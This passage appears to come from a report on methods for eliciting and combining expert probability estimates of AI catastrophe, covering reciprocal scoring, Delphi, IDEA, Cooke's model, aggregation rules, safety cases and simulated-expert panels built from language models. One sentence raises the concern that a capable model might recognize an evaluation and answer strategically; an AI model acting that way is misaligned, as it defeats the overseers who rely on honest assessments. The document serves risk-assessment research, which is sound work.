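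The Forecasting Research Institute sorted the tournament's participants by their accuracy on the resolved questions and found no significant correlation between accuracy and their estimates of any long-term risk. The most accurate participants didn't consistently give higher or lower estimates than the others.

Short-term skill may still be relevant. *The forecasting proficiency test*, by a forecaster who took part in the Good Judgment Project, estimates that it takes about 100 questions to distinguish consistent accuracy from luck. With 38 questions, many of them not about AI, luck may account for much of the ranking, which would hide a real correlation. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* says we probably can't avoid assuming, to some extent, that people who are calibrated in the short term will also do well in the long term. So far, that assumption lacks support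 for estimates of catastrophic AI risk, where it matters most.

Better-chosen questions could test more of the reasoning. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend clusters of early warning signs that correlate strongly with the long-term outcome but weakly with one another. For an AI release, a developer could ask its staff whether outsiders will defeat a safeguard within a month, or how many serious security incidents users will report by the end of the year. These questions concern what happens once a dangerous ability exists. By asking similar questions at different times, the developer would also learn whether staff become more optimistic as a launch approaches.

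The same authors think tournaments can be valuable even if nobody can see more than a few years ahead. They expect the most useful forecasters to be those who revise short-range estimates quickly and so guide a series of small policy changes. This approach suits a developer who can tighten access to a model after release. It helps less with the decision to publish a model's weights, which the developer can't reverse.

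### Scoring forecasters against each other

*Reciprocal scoring* judges forecasts against other forecasters' estimates when the outcome is not yet known. An organizer divides skilled forecasters into two groups and rewards each person for predicting the other group's median estimate. The organizer can therefore score a forecast for 2100 within days. The reasoning is that a forecaster who expects the other group to study the evidence carefully can best predict their answer by doing the same.

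If three forecasters win a prize only when they give the same answer, they can all say zero without doing any research. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad et al., 2021) shows that this stops working if at least one forecaster always does the research and the others know it, because anyone who says zero would then fail to match her. It also recommends keeping the membership of each team secret, so that friends on opposite teams can't agree on an answer.

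In a preprint that had not been peer reviewed, the researchers tested the method on questions whose answers would become known. They asked 1,284 online volunteers to forecast ten quantities about four weeks ahead, including COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices, and randomly assigned them to three groups. In one group, the most accurate forecasters would win $100 prizes. In another, the prizes would go to those whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. In the control group, the researchers would draw the winners at random.

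| Group | Median error, in standard deviations (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Rewarded for accuracy | −0.53 |
| Rewarded for matching the panel | −0.52 |
| Prize drawn at random | −0.34 |
| Superforecasters, rewarded for accuracy | −0.87 |

On this measure, rewarding volunteers for matching the panel worked as well as rewarding them for accuracy, and both groups clearly beat the controls. On a second measure, which covered each person's whole range of uncertainty, the accuracy group did slightly better than the matching group (−0.61 against −0.51). Reciprocal scoring can therefore motivate people to look for answers, at least when a search engine would help them find evidence.

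A prize for matching the other forecasters can't correct an error that the whole group shares. In the paper's model, forecasters care about both the truth and the prize, so a forecaster's best report is a weighted average of her own estimate and the answer she expects from the others. The model assumes that everyone's information is centered on the truth, in which case the two agree. But if she believes 0.5%, expects the others to say 3% and gives the prize three times as much weight as the truth, her best report is about 2.4%. A bigger prize would move her report closer to 3%, whether or not the group was right.

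In 2022, for example, a forecaster who correctly expected a gold-level Olympiad result by 2025 would have earned the best reciprocal score against the superforecasters by matching their forecast of 2.3%. Karger and colleagues reply that forecasters with strong records are unlikely to share such a bias. But those records come from ordinary questions, and the superforecasters who gave 2.3% had strong records too.

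The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that participants in the 2022 tournament who were better at predicting other people's views gave lower estimates of every kind of existential risk. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, add that the participants most concerned about AI expected others' long-range estimates of AI risk to be higher than they were. These participants' short-range forecasts weren't unusually extreme. The paper suggests that people may search for confirming evidence more freely when the outcome is unlikely to embarrass them.

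People's tendency to assume that others think as they do is a simpler explanation for the first result than the one some people draw from it, that the lower estimates are more trustworthy. Most participants gave low estimates, so a participant who believed 0.4% and assumed that everyone agreed would have come close to the superforecasters' median without any special insight, while one who believed 30% would have missed badly. To separate skill from this tendency, the organizers could compare participants who held the same view of AI risk and see whether those who better predicted others' estimates were also more accurate on questions with known answers.

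### Should governments use these probabilities?

Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) think the failure of these checks makes the estimates unfit for use in public policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they say that a forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic in only three ways.

A forecaster can count similar events, as a car insurer does, but nothing in the past resembles extinction caused by AI. She can calculate from a theory, as astronomers do when they use physics and thousands of small asteroid impacts to estimate how often large ones occur, but there is no comparable theory of AI development. Or she can offer her own judgment and point to her record. Narayanan and Kapoor call such an estimate a guess, and cite the wide spread of answers in the tournament.

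Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that people can't tell from a forecaster's record whether the forecaster exaggerates tiny risks. They compare a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event with one who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, they calculate that showing the first forecaster is better would take about a hundred million forecasts using the logarithmic score, and a trillion using the Brier score.

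Those figures assume that the two people forecast different events, so luck in which questions each person gets hides the tiny difference in skill. If they answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough under either rule. If every event had a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough. So we could in principle detect a forecaster's habit of exaggerating small risks, but the 1,000 questions would have to be about other risks, such as floods or bank failures, which the forecaster might judge better or worse than AI risk.

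They also object that the logarithmic score encourages high estimates, because it gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns 0% to something that happens. They explain that someone with a wide range of uncertainty does best to report the mean of that range instead of the median. This isn't a distortion, because the mean is also the right figure to use in a decision, as explained earlier.

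Their political argument doesn't depend on scoring. They argue that a government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they can examine, especially if the burden falls mainly on some of them, such as companies that rely on openly released models. "An expert feels the risk is 10%" is a poor reason by that standard. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to companies using such forecasts privately, or to forecasts of AI milestones, where a forecaster can build up a relevant record.

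The usual reply is that a decision implies a probability even if nobody states one. Suppose a safety rule would cost $10 billion and halve the chance of a catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion. Its expected saving is $5 trillion times the probability of the catastrophe, so it is worth adopting if that probability is above 0.2%. A government that accepts these figures and rejects the rule on grounds of cost is acting as if the probability were lower. Refusing to discuss the probability only makes that assumption harder to challenge.

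A reader made a related point in a comment on the essay, arguing that if the risk is so uncertain, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their claim that restricting AI development would probably increase it. They recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked whether policies should also help if the risk is high.

This reply shows that a government can't avoid the question, but it doesn't make anyone's answer more accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor could also say that a government may need a better justification for restricting people than for leaving them alone, so cost isn't the only ground for rejecting a rule. They use the same asymmetry to set aside the possibility that experts underestimate the risk, since people cite high estimates to justify restrictions. But when a developer cites a low estimate to justify a release, the low estimate needs defending.

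The government can make some decisions even with unreliable estimates. If careful people put the chance of the $10 trillion catastrophe anywhere from 0.25% to 12%, the rule passes at both ends of the range, so the government doesn't need to know who is right. If the rule cost $100 billion, the break-even probability would be 2%, which is inside the range. The decision would then depend on whose estimate the government used, and it couldn't use calibration or reciprocal scoring to choose.

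## Structured methods for eliciting expert probabilities

If scores can't show whose estimate to use, a government or developer can still choose a procedure for collecting and combining estimates before it sees any of them. This is called *structured elicitation*. Nuclear regulators and food safety agencies have used such procedures for years, and AI researchers have begun to use them too.

Most of these procedures grew out of research on mistakes in reasoning. *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis* (Montibeller and von Winterfeldt, 2015) distinguishes these mistakes, called cognitive biases, from motivational biases. Cognitive biases include anchoring, or staying too close to the first number one thinks of, and overconfidence, which leads experts to give ranges that are too narrow. In a motivational bias, a judgment shifts because of what someone wants or stands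 to gain, as in wishful thinking and the allegiance effect.

Better questions help an expert who anchors because she still wants the right answer, but an expert who hopes the model will be released can follow every instruction and keep her bias. For example, she can widen her range when the facilitator warns her about overconfidence, list three reasons why she might be wrong, and still put her best guess where she would like it to be. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt consider motivational biases hard to correct, and much of their advice on them amounts to consulting people with different points of view.

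A hard test for any procedure is therefore whether it can detect bias in a panel whose members all work for the company that wants to release the model. To pass, it would have to reveal that each member, without quite noticing, was reporting a quarter of the risk that the evidence supports.

### Delphi

In a Delphi study, experts first give their estimates and reasons separately. A facilitator then shows everyone an anonymous summary, and each expert may revise. After a few rounds, the facilitator combines the final answers. The method aims to reduce conformity and deference to status. Because the answers are anonymous, a junior researcher can contradict a famous one without embarrassment. Sharing reasons also reveals when experts have misread a question.

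Rowe and Wright's review, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), found that Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of separate estimates in twelve studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. They were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and less accurate in one, also with two ties. Many participants were students answering general-knowledge questions, so the result may not extend to specialists judging an unprecedented event.

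*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study of 272 experts, is the largest AI application and ran three rounds in late 2025. Experts divided their probability among five levels of severity for each risk they knew about. Their average probability of a catastrophic outcome by late 2030 was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks, assuming governments and companies took no additional measures. Dangerous AI capabilities ranked highest at 21.5%, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21.0%. With "pragmatic" safeguards, both fell to about 12%, and no risk fell below 5%.

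These figures depend heavily on the definition of catastrophe, which covers more than a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or intangible harms such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. A single severe hurricane can cause $100 billion in losses. The study acknowledges that these harms may not be equally bad, and that small changes in the definitions could move a risk across the 10% line. Earlier forecasting tournaments with stricter definitions, in one case 800 million deaths, produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

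The experts also never estimated the chance of at least one catastrophe, and a reader cannot find it by adding up the 18 risks. If each risk had a 10% chance and they were independent, the combined chance would be 1 − 0.9^18, or 85%. If they were all aspects of the same disaster, it could be as low as 21.5%, the figure for the most likely risk.

The Delphi method would not reveal the bias that the panel of colleagues shares. Anonymity protects a member who disagrees with the others, but nobody on this panel thinks the risk is as high as the evidence supports. Their estimates might range from 0.02% to 0.2% in the first round and from 0.05% to 0.1% in the last, all far too low. The manager who receives the result would see that the experts had converged and might trust it more.

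### IDEA

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) adds to Delphi a conversation between experts and a more careful way of asking how uncertain they are. Experts investigate the question and answer it alone, discuss their differences with a facilitator, then answer again in private. The facilitator averages the second answers without pressing for agreement.

Experts give four numbers for each question: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the lowest and highest values. Letting experts choose their own confidence level is meant to reduce overconfidence. The facilitator can then stretch every range to the same confidence level. If an expert gives a range of 1% to 4%, with a best guess of 2% and 60% confidence, the facilitator gets a 90% range by multiplying the distance from the best guess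 to each limit by 90/60. The lower limit becomes 2 − 1 × 1.5 = 0.5%, and the upper limit becomes 2 + 2 × 1.5 = 5%. This method works poorly for very small probabilities. For example, if an expert gives a range of 0.01% to 1%, with a best guess of 0.1% and 50% confidence, the lower limit of the 90% range falls below zero.

Hemming and colleagues tested the protocol in 2018 by asking 76 people, randomly divided into eight groups, to predict 14 events and measurements on the Great Barrier Reef. Group averages almost always did better than individual estimates, and discussion improved both.

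*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applied IDEA to ransomware attacks on small businesses. The research team invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine accepted. They estimated up to ten factors, such as the number of attackers, supposing that AI could solve security tasks at each of five levels of difficulty. This required up to 50 sets of estimates per person. Superforecasters led the discussion between rounds. Because the process takes weeks or months, the team was able to use a human panel for only one of its nine attack scenarios.

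The team also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group average. An expert who has noticed that eight colleagues disagree probably should. The correlation between distance from the average and width of the range was 0.08 for one expert and 0.8 for another, the lowest and highest values, with a mean of 0.38. Some experts were apparently as confident when they disagreed with the group as when they agreed with it.

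This kind of procedure is well suited to catching the mistake made by the expert who gave a number three times lower than the baseline. The baseline described attackers without useful AI, so a facilitator can ask why the figure for attackers who have it is so much lower. But if an expert lowers all 50 estimates by a tenth, the facilitator has nothing to ask about. The company panel would escape questioning for the same reason, unless the facilitator knew enough to challenge arguments that every member accepted.

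### SHELF

The Sheffield Elicitation Framework, or SHELF, aims for a single probability distribution that the whole group can accept. The facilitator first assembles the evidence in a dossier. Each expert then privately writes down the lowest and highest plausible values, a median, and the quartiles. Asking for the limits first keeps experts from anchoring on a best guess and adding a little on each side. The facilitator fits a curve to each expert's numbers and shows all the curves to the group, which discusses why they differ.

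In the last step, the experts settle on the distribution that a "rational impartial observer" would hold after reading the dossier and hearing the discussion, even if they still disagree among themselves. The steps draw on decades of psychological research, but there is little direct evidence that the final distributions are more accurate than a simple average of the experts' individual ones.

Asking employees to set their role aside and answer as an impartial observer may not remove motivated bias, because they have to imagine what that observer would think. When Moore and colleagues asked buyers' and sellers' agents for impartial valuations, the two sides' valuations still differed by millions of dollars.

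### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke's method tests experts before relying on them. Along with the real questions, an analyst asks perhaps ten or twenty *seed questions*, whose answers the experts don't know but the analyst already knows or will soon learn. For each quantity, an expert states a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile. For a calibrated expert, about 5% of the true values fall below the 5th percentile, 45% between the 5th percentile and the median, 45% between the median and the 95th percentile, and 5% above the 95th percentile.

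Call these expected shares p_i and the shares actually observed s_i. The gap between them is

D = Σ s_i ln(s_i / p_i)

The expert's *calibration score* is the probability that a perfectly calibrated person would have a gap at least this large by bad luck. (With N seed questions, 2ND approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.)

| True values in each of the four ranges, out of 20 | What it suggests | Calibration score |
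|---|---|---|
| 1, 9, 9, 1 | well calibrated | 1 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | overconfident | about 0.0001 |
| 0, 4, 12, 4 | estimates too low | about 0.009 |

An expert could score fairly well on calibration by giving enormous, almost uninformative ranges. The *information score* therefore rewards ranges that are narrow compared with a flat distribution over all the plausible values. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if their calibration score falls below a cutoff. Calibration scores can differ between experts by factors of thousands, and information scores usually differ by much less, so narrow ranges can't make up for poor calibration.

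The evidence for this method's accuracy is better than for the other procedures because every study includes its own test questions. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (2021), analyzed 530 experts and 580 test questions. Combining the experts' full distributions with equal weights improved predictions by 46% over averaging their medians. Weighting the distributions by performance raised the improvement to 65%, so most of the gain came from using the experts' uncertainty.

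Cooke's model could detect the company panel's bias, but only with the right seed questions. If the questions concern ransomware payments or the cost of computer chips, employees have no reason to skew their answers and will earn good scores, which will then give them weight on the one question where they are biased. The analyst should instead ask questions to which the company would prefer a particular answer, such as how many users got around the last model's safeguards in its first month, or how many serious bugs outside testers found after the company's own team had finished. If the true numbers repeatedly fall in the upper half of the employees' ranges, that is evidence that the employees share a tendency to underestimate such problems. Reweighting the panel can't remove a bias its members share, so the analyst would have to adjust the estimates or find other experts.

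### The nuclear industry's SSHAC levels

In the 1980s, two large studies of earthquake danger at nuclear plants in the eastern United States reached very different results. The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) examined why and concluded in 1997 that many of the pitfalls in such work were procedural rather than technical. In one of the two studies, a single expert's model of ground shaking had heavily influenced the average. The committee proposed four levels of effort for these studies, and regulators ask for higher levels when more is at stake.

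| Level | How the assessment works |
|---|---|
| 1 | A small team reviews the literature and represents the range of expert views itself |
| 2 | The team also contacts specialists to learn about their data and models |
| 3 | Specialists present and defend their models in workshops, and the team weighs them |
| 4 | A panel of experts evaluates the models individually, and a facilitator combines their assessments |

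SSHAC is designed mainly to keep experts from ignoring models other than their own. It separates the role of "proponent," who may argue for a favorite theory, from that of "evaluator," who must weigh all the defensible theories, including those she dislikes. At the upper two levels, peer reviewers follow the work from the start instead of reading a finished report.

Nobody can say whether the process improves accuracy, because the earthquakes in question may come once in ten thousand years or less often. It does produce a record of which models the evaluators considered and why they weighted them as they did.

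Level 1 would not catch the company panel's bias at all if the company's own staff formed the team. Levels 3 and 4 have a better chance, because outside specialists can defend a view of the danger that no employee holds, and the evaluators must explain in writing if they give that view little weight. Any protection depends on who takes part, so a developer that copied the workshops but invited only its own staff would just record in detail what they already think.

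### Five experts and three answers

However an analyst collects the estimates, she usually has to combine them. Suppose five experts put the probability that a release leads to catastrophe at 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% and 10%. The arithmetic mean is their sum divided by five:

(0.01 + 0.1 + 0.5 + 1 + 10) / 5 = 2.32%

The median is the middle answer, 0.5%. To find the geometric mean of odds, the analyst converts each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the five odds together, takes the fifth root and converts the result back to a probability, 0.35%.

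With the same expert estimates, the release decision can depend on the aggregation rule. If the release threshold is 1%, the developer would hold the model back under the arithmetic mean but could release it under the other two rules. If the threshold is 0.4%, the developer could release it only under the geometric mean.

| Rule | All five experts | Without the 10% expert | Without the 0.01% expert |
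|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 2.32% | 0.40% | 2.90% |
| Median | 0.50% | 0.30% | 0.75% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.35% | 0.15% | 0.86% |

Each rule for combining estimates can be justified. The arithmetic mean is right if exactly one of the experts has the true probability and each is equally likely to be that person. Most of the risk then comes from the chance that the worried expert is correct, which a decision-maker shouldn't ignore. The geometric mean of odds suits experts who interpret the same evidence and err by similar factors in both directions. When everyone learns the same new fact, it also gives the same result whether the analyst combines the estimates before or after they are updated. The median ignores extreme answers, which is useful if they are mistakes but not if they come from the only expert who understood the problem.

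The rules also differ in how easily one expert can manipulate the result. If the most optimistic expert changes 0.01% to 0.0001%, the arithmetic mean stays at 2.32%, but the geometric mean of the odds drops from 0.35% to 0.14%. An answer of exactly zero would make it zero. If the most worried expert changes 10% to 50%, the arithmetic mean rises to 10.3%, but the geometric mean rises only to 0.55%. Neither change affects the median. An analyst who hopes for a release could skew the result as much by choosing the rule after seeing the estimates, so she should commit to one beforehand.

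No averaging method corrects a bias that all the experts share. If all five work for the developer and each reports a quarter of the figure given above, the three results fall to 0.58%, 0.125% and 0.09%, all below the 1% threshold. The developer can then truthfully say that its conclusion doesn't depend on the averaging method.

Real panels can be just as skewed. The study of 272 experts reported means, so a minority with high answers could have raised them considerably. In the ransomware study, which weighted experts equally, the mean of the human panel's distribution for total risk was above its 75th percentile.

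### Multiplying along a chain

Experts often know more about the parts of a catastrophe than about the whole. *Decomposition* means having them estimate the parts and calculating the whole from their estimates. In the ransomware study, the expected yearly damage is the number of attackers multiplied by the number of attempts each one makes, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. The probability of success is the product of the probabilities of each step, such as getting into the network and then encrypting the files, with each probability estimated assuming the attacker has completed the previous step.

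Errors in the same direction compound along such a chain, while errors in opposite directions partly cancel. If an expert is off by 10% on each of ten factors, in random directions, the product is typically off by a factor of about 1.4. If she is 10% too low on all ten, the product is 35% of what it should be (0.9^10), and if she is 10% too high on all ten, it is 2.6 times what it should be. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt list decomposition as a remedy for wishful thinking, but only if people judge the parts realistically.

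The same multiplication is a problem for *safety cases*, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined part of a safety case for the claim that a developer would detect any new type of AI-enabled cyberattack and take its model offline within seven days. The claim rested on seven components, all of which had to hold. To be 95% confident in the whole claim, a reader would need about 99.3% confidence in each component, because 0.993^7 is about 0.95. If the true figure for each were 97%, which few reviewers could tell from 99.3%, confidence in the whole claim would be only 81%.

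This also penalizes thoroughness, because splitting a vague claim into several precise ones adds terms to the product and makes the safety case look weaker, even if the argument has improved. The method that Barrett and colleagues applied lets the assessor compensate by raising the result manually. This is reasonable in principle, but it gives a developer's staff another number to choose when they already know which result they want.

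Dependence between the steps can matter more than any of the individual estimates. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a workshop of 22 experts, some of whom had also worked on the ransomware study. It points out that a model with ten factors has 45 pairs that might be correlated, and that most current models assume none are. But an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. Say an attack has three steps and the system has a 10% chance of being able to do each. The probability that it can do all three is 0.1% if the abilities are independent, but 10% if one underlying skill determines all of them.

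A chain also covers only the paths that somebody thought of. Jackson and colleagues report that many existing methods may therefore give only a lower bound on the total risk. A lower bound can show that a release is too dangerous, but not that it is safe. The company panel can lower its total by leaving out an awkward scenario as too speculative, without understating any single probability.

### Panels of simulated experts

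Human panels are slow and expensive, so researchers have tried replacing them with language models. Barrett and colleagues ran a Delphi study with 50 simulated experts, all copies of OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini, assigned 40 different roles such as economist or policy analyst. Each copy gave a probability, received a summary of the others' answers and answered again, until the answers agreed closely enough or five rounds had passed.

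They tested the method on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that had resolved after the model's training data ended. The simulated panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, although its probabilities were less extreme. This result is only mildly encouraging, because calibration alone doesn't show that a forecaster can tell likely events from unlikely ones. The final average gave more weight to copies of the model whose answers changed least between rounds. In a human panel, that rule would favor people who ignore their colleagues' arguments.

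The panel then estimated the probability that each of eight specific doubts about a cyber safety case was justified. It gave 66% for the concern that evaluators might bias their tasks under pressure and 67% for the concern that developers have an incentive not to shut a model down. Seven of the eight estimates fell between 62% and 73%. Ten repetitions of the study differed by only a few points, which shows that the method is reproducible but not that its estimates are accurate, because every repetition used the same model.

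*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* compares simulated experts with a human panel. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played five cybersecurity experts and estimated the same ransomware factors as the panel. For probabilities, the simulated experts stayed within 6% of the humans on average. For quantities such as the number of attackers, their estimates were up to 70% lower. These gaps compounded, and in some cases the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times as large as the simulated experts'. The simulated experts also varied less among themselves, and sometimes estimated that an AI able to solve harder tasks would help attackers less. The other eight scenarios had no human panel, so their results depend on the simulated experts and on one human reviewer who looked for implausible values.

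We don't know who was closer to the truth. But the same training shaped all five personas of the model, so agreement among them is weak evidence, as it would be among five employees of one company. Jackson and colleagues also worry about circularity, because the tool that estimates the risk belongs to the same family of systems as the one that might cause harm. They note that a more capable model might recognize an evaluation and answer strategically. Mixing models from several developers would help reduce bias from one company's training, but not bias from text that all the models were trained on. Cooke's seed questions could be useful here, because a model can easily answer thousands of them.

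### More than one number

All of these procedures produce a probability or a distribution of probabilities. In the CSET brief *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) proposes also asking how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. The answers give three numbers that add up to one, written [C, N, I], where C is certainty of catastrophe, N is certainty of no catastrophe, and I is ignorance. For the brief's six-sided die, which has one known star, two known blanks and three unseen sides, the numbers are [1/6, 2/6, 3/6].

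*Belief*, in the technical sense, is C. *Plausibility* is 1 − N, or what the contrary evidence leaves open. Lohn calculates the probability as C/(C + N), which gives 1/3 for the die. Very different states of mind can produce the same probability. An expert with [0.25, 0.75, 0] and one with [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] would both say 25%, but the first claims to know everything relevant and considers a catastrophe fairly unlikely, while the second has hardly any evidence either way.

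Large disagreements can also be smaller than they look. In one study, a group of skeptics gave a probability of 0.1% and a group of worried experts gave 25%. Lohn shows that the two groups could have had identical Beliefs. The skeptics might hold [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the worried group [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. They would then agree about the case for catastrophe and disagree only about how much evidence there is against it. Neither group was asked for its Beliefs, so we don't know whether they actually agreed.

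Choosing a rule is a more serious problem when combining triplets than when combining single probabilities. Suppose two experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the rest of each answer is ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%, because each has contributed independent evidence for the danger and none against it. If the rest is certainty that there will be no catastrophe, Dempster's rule, a common choice, gives a Belief of 4.2%. Yager's rule, which treats the conflict between the experts as ignorance, gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. When both experts have read the same articles, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which for ordinary probabilities amounts to the geometric mean of odds. He acknowledges that the wide variation in results between rules is an important shortcoming, and that people have had less practice with these quantities than with probabilities.

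The conversion to a probability also gives odd results for an unprecedented event. If an expert has no direct evidence for a catastrophe, a trace of evidence against it and almost total ignorance, [0, 0.001, 0.999], Lohn's formula gives a probability of exactly zero, though few people in that position would bet their lives that the catastrophe won't happen.

For a release decision, one clear advantage of the triplet is that asking for I makes experts state how much the evidence leaves undecided, which is where a motive can most influence their estimates. But anyone who reports the result must now choose which number to quote. With the skeptics' triplet, a developer could announce a Belief of 0.05% and a critic a Plausibility of 50%, and both would be quoting the same experts correctly. The release rule also still requires a single probability to compare with p*. And the company panel could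 still bias its triplet by leaning toward N whenever the evidence was doubtful.

### What the 2026 workshop left unsolved

Jackson and colleagues list several unsolved problems. Experts who understand both AI and a field such as biological weapons are rare. Skilled generalist forecasters are easier to find and do as well as specialists on some questions, but it is unclear whether they can judge how much a given AI ability helps with a particular step of an attack. For simulated experts, Jackson and colleagues call for comparing different models first, then different ways of prompting them.

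They also suggest that researchers rely on expert judgment partly because tests measure what an AI system can do, but not how many criminals would use it or how defenders would respond. Better tests would leave less for experts to estimate.

Since nobody can check the estimates against real catastrophes, workshop participants discussed substitutes. One is a controlled trial that tests a single link in a chain, for example by measuring how much an AI system helps novice hackers with a set task. Such a trial could expose a bias the experts share about that link, because it compares their estimates with measured results rather than with each other. Another is to vary each input and see whether the model's result or its ranking of the most important factors changes much. This identifies estimates that deserve more attention, but it would not reveal the company panel's bias, since a model can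 be stable even when every input is somewhat too low.

Workshop participants thought that, to avoid conflicts of interest, no organization should help a developer with its risk model and later audit the same model. Some wanted developers to build the basic models and outsiders to challenge those models with information of their own.

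## Ways to keep the estimate apart from the release decision

A company can combine its experts' estimates correctly and still get a figure that is too low if the experts know which answer would let the product ship. Other remedies instead change what the experts know, who sees their answers and who checks them. Hardly anyone has tested these measures on estimates of AI risk, so most of the evidence comes from medicine, forensic science and forecasting.

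### Fixing the threshold first

A developer that chooses its release threshold after seeing the estimate can always choose one that the estimate passes. If it commits to a threshold of 0.1% before testing begins, staff who want a release can still lower the estimate, but nobody can raise the threshold to 0.3% when the estimate comes out at 0.2%.

Medical trials suggest how much such commitments matter. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) compared large, publicly funded US trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit. Of 25 published later, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance, only 2 did. Registration stops researchers from picking whichever outcome looks best after they see the results, which probably explains part of the drop. Standard treatment may also have improved, leaving less for a new drug to add.

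A threshold chosen early can turn out to be badly worded, and the company must then either follow a rule that makes little sense or break its commitment. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) expects Anthropic and its rivals to rewrite or get around a threshold whenever a model crosses it but seems harmless. He accepts that companies should sometimes loosen their rules, but wants a much stricter standard for doing so while a model is awaiting a decision. One way to do this is to apply new wording only from the next model onward. A company that can't wait could judge the pending model under both versions and publish both results.

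A threshold is easiest to set when no model is near it. Anthropic's CoBench test measures how many of the company's past research problems a model can diagnose. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic thinks a score of 85% would indicate a model able to replace its research staff, and that its best internal model scored 62.8%. Nobody gains much now by arguing for a threshold of 90% instead, but someone who wants to release a model that scores 86% might.

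Verbal ratings are harder to define precisely in advance. In August 2026 Anthropic retrospectively changed one of its February ratings from "very low" to "low". Neither phrase had a numerical definition, so an outsider can't tell whether the estimate or the meaning of the words changed.

### Hiding the threshold and the release date

Suppose an employee believes the risk is 0.12% and knows that the threshold is 0.1%. If she shades her answer to 0.09%, she has hardly changed it, but she has decided the release. Now suppose she knows only that the threshold lies somewhere between 0.01% and 1%, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The same change matters only if the threshold falls between 0.09% and 0.12%, which has a probability of

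ln(0.12/0.09) / ln(1/0.01) ≈ 6%

Hiding the release threshold from an estimator can't remove her motive to lower her estimate, because she still knows that a lower number favors release. But it makes a small, deniable shift much less useful, and a large shift is easier for colleagues to notice.

Forensic scientists have better evidence on how outside information affects expert judgment. In a 2006 experiment by the psychologist Itiel Dror and two colleagues, five fingerprint examiners each looked at a pair of prints they had declared a match in a real case years earlier. This time, they were told that the prints came from a notorious case in which the FBI had wrongly identified a suspect. Three now said the prints did not match, one said there was too little information to decide, and one stood by the original verdict.

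Five people is a small sample, but a later study suggests the same thing. Dror and Hampikian (2011) sent DNA results from a gang rape case to 17 analysts who knew nothing about the case. The original analysts, who knew that one suspect had accused another, had concluded that the accused man's DNA could be in the sample. Only one of the 17 agreed, while 12 ruled him out and four found the results inconclusive. Differences between laboratories may account for some of the disagreement.

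Dror and other researchers recommend *sequential unmasking*, in which a forensic examiner gets each piece of information only when she needs it. She records her analysis of the crime-scene fingerprint before she sees the suspect's print. She may revise the analysis afterward, within limits, but the first version stays on file.

An AI developer could do something similar. A scorer would first read a mix of test transcripts from the new model and older models, without knowing which model produced each. After she recorded her scores, a second person would estimate the chance that the new model has the dangerous ability. A third would learn which safeguards the company plans and estimate the chance of a catastrophe. Only then would someone else compare the result with the threshold. In the earlier example of 40 test runs, a scorer who hoped for a release could not count the eight doubtful runs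 as failures for the new model alone. She could still be lenient toward every model, so the organizer should include some transcripts that independent experts have already scored.

This takes more people and more time, and each person sees less of the whole. The organizer must also decide which facts are relevant to the risk. Planned safeguards are relevant, and a release date can be if it determines whether engineers will finish a safeguard in time. The date may also be impossible to hide in a company where everyone talks about the launch.

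Hiding the threshold also conflicts with publishing it in advance. A board could deposit the number with an outside auditor, who would reveal it after the experts had recorded their estimates. Outsiders could then verify that nobody had changed it, but they couldn't debate it before the company used it. If the threshold is already public, the company can ask experts only for the probability of each step toward a catastrophe and have someone else multiply them. An expert estimating a single step, such as the chance that a novice gets past a filter, has no obvious limit to stay under.

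### Anonymous answers and even-handed checks

Anonymity removes employees' fear that a manager will hold an unwelcome estimate against them. It helps them report what they believe, but it doesn't correct bias in those beliefs, as the private valuations in Moore and colleagues' experiments suggest.

Among sixteen colleagues, leaving names off a form may not hide much, because a comment about one's own research can identify its writer. A technique that the statistician Stanley Warner pioneered in 1965 gives stronger protection by adding chance to the answers. In one version, each person secretly tosses a coin, answers a yes-or-no question truthfully after heads and says yes after tails. Nobody can then tell whether any particular yes is sincere. If y is the share of yes answers, the share of people who would sincerely say yes is about

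f = 2y − 1

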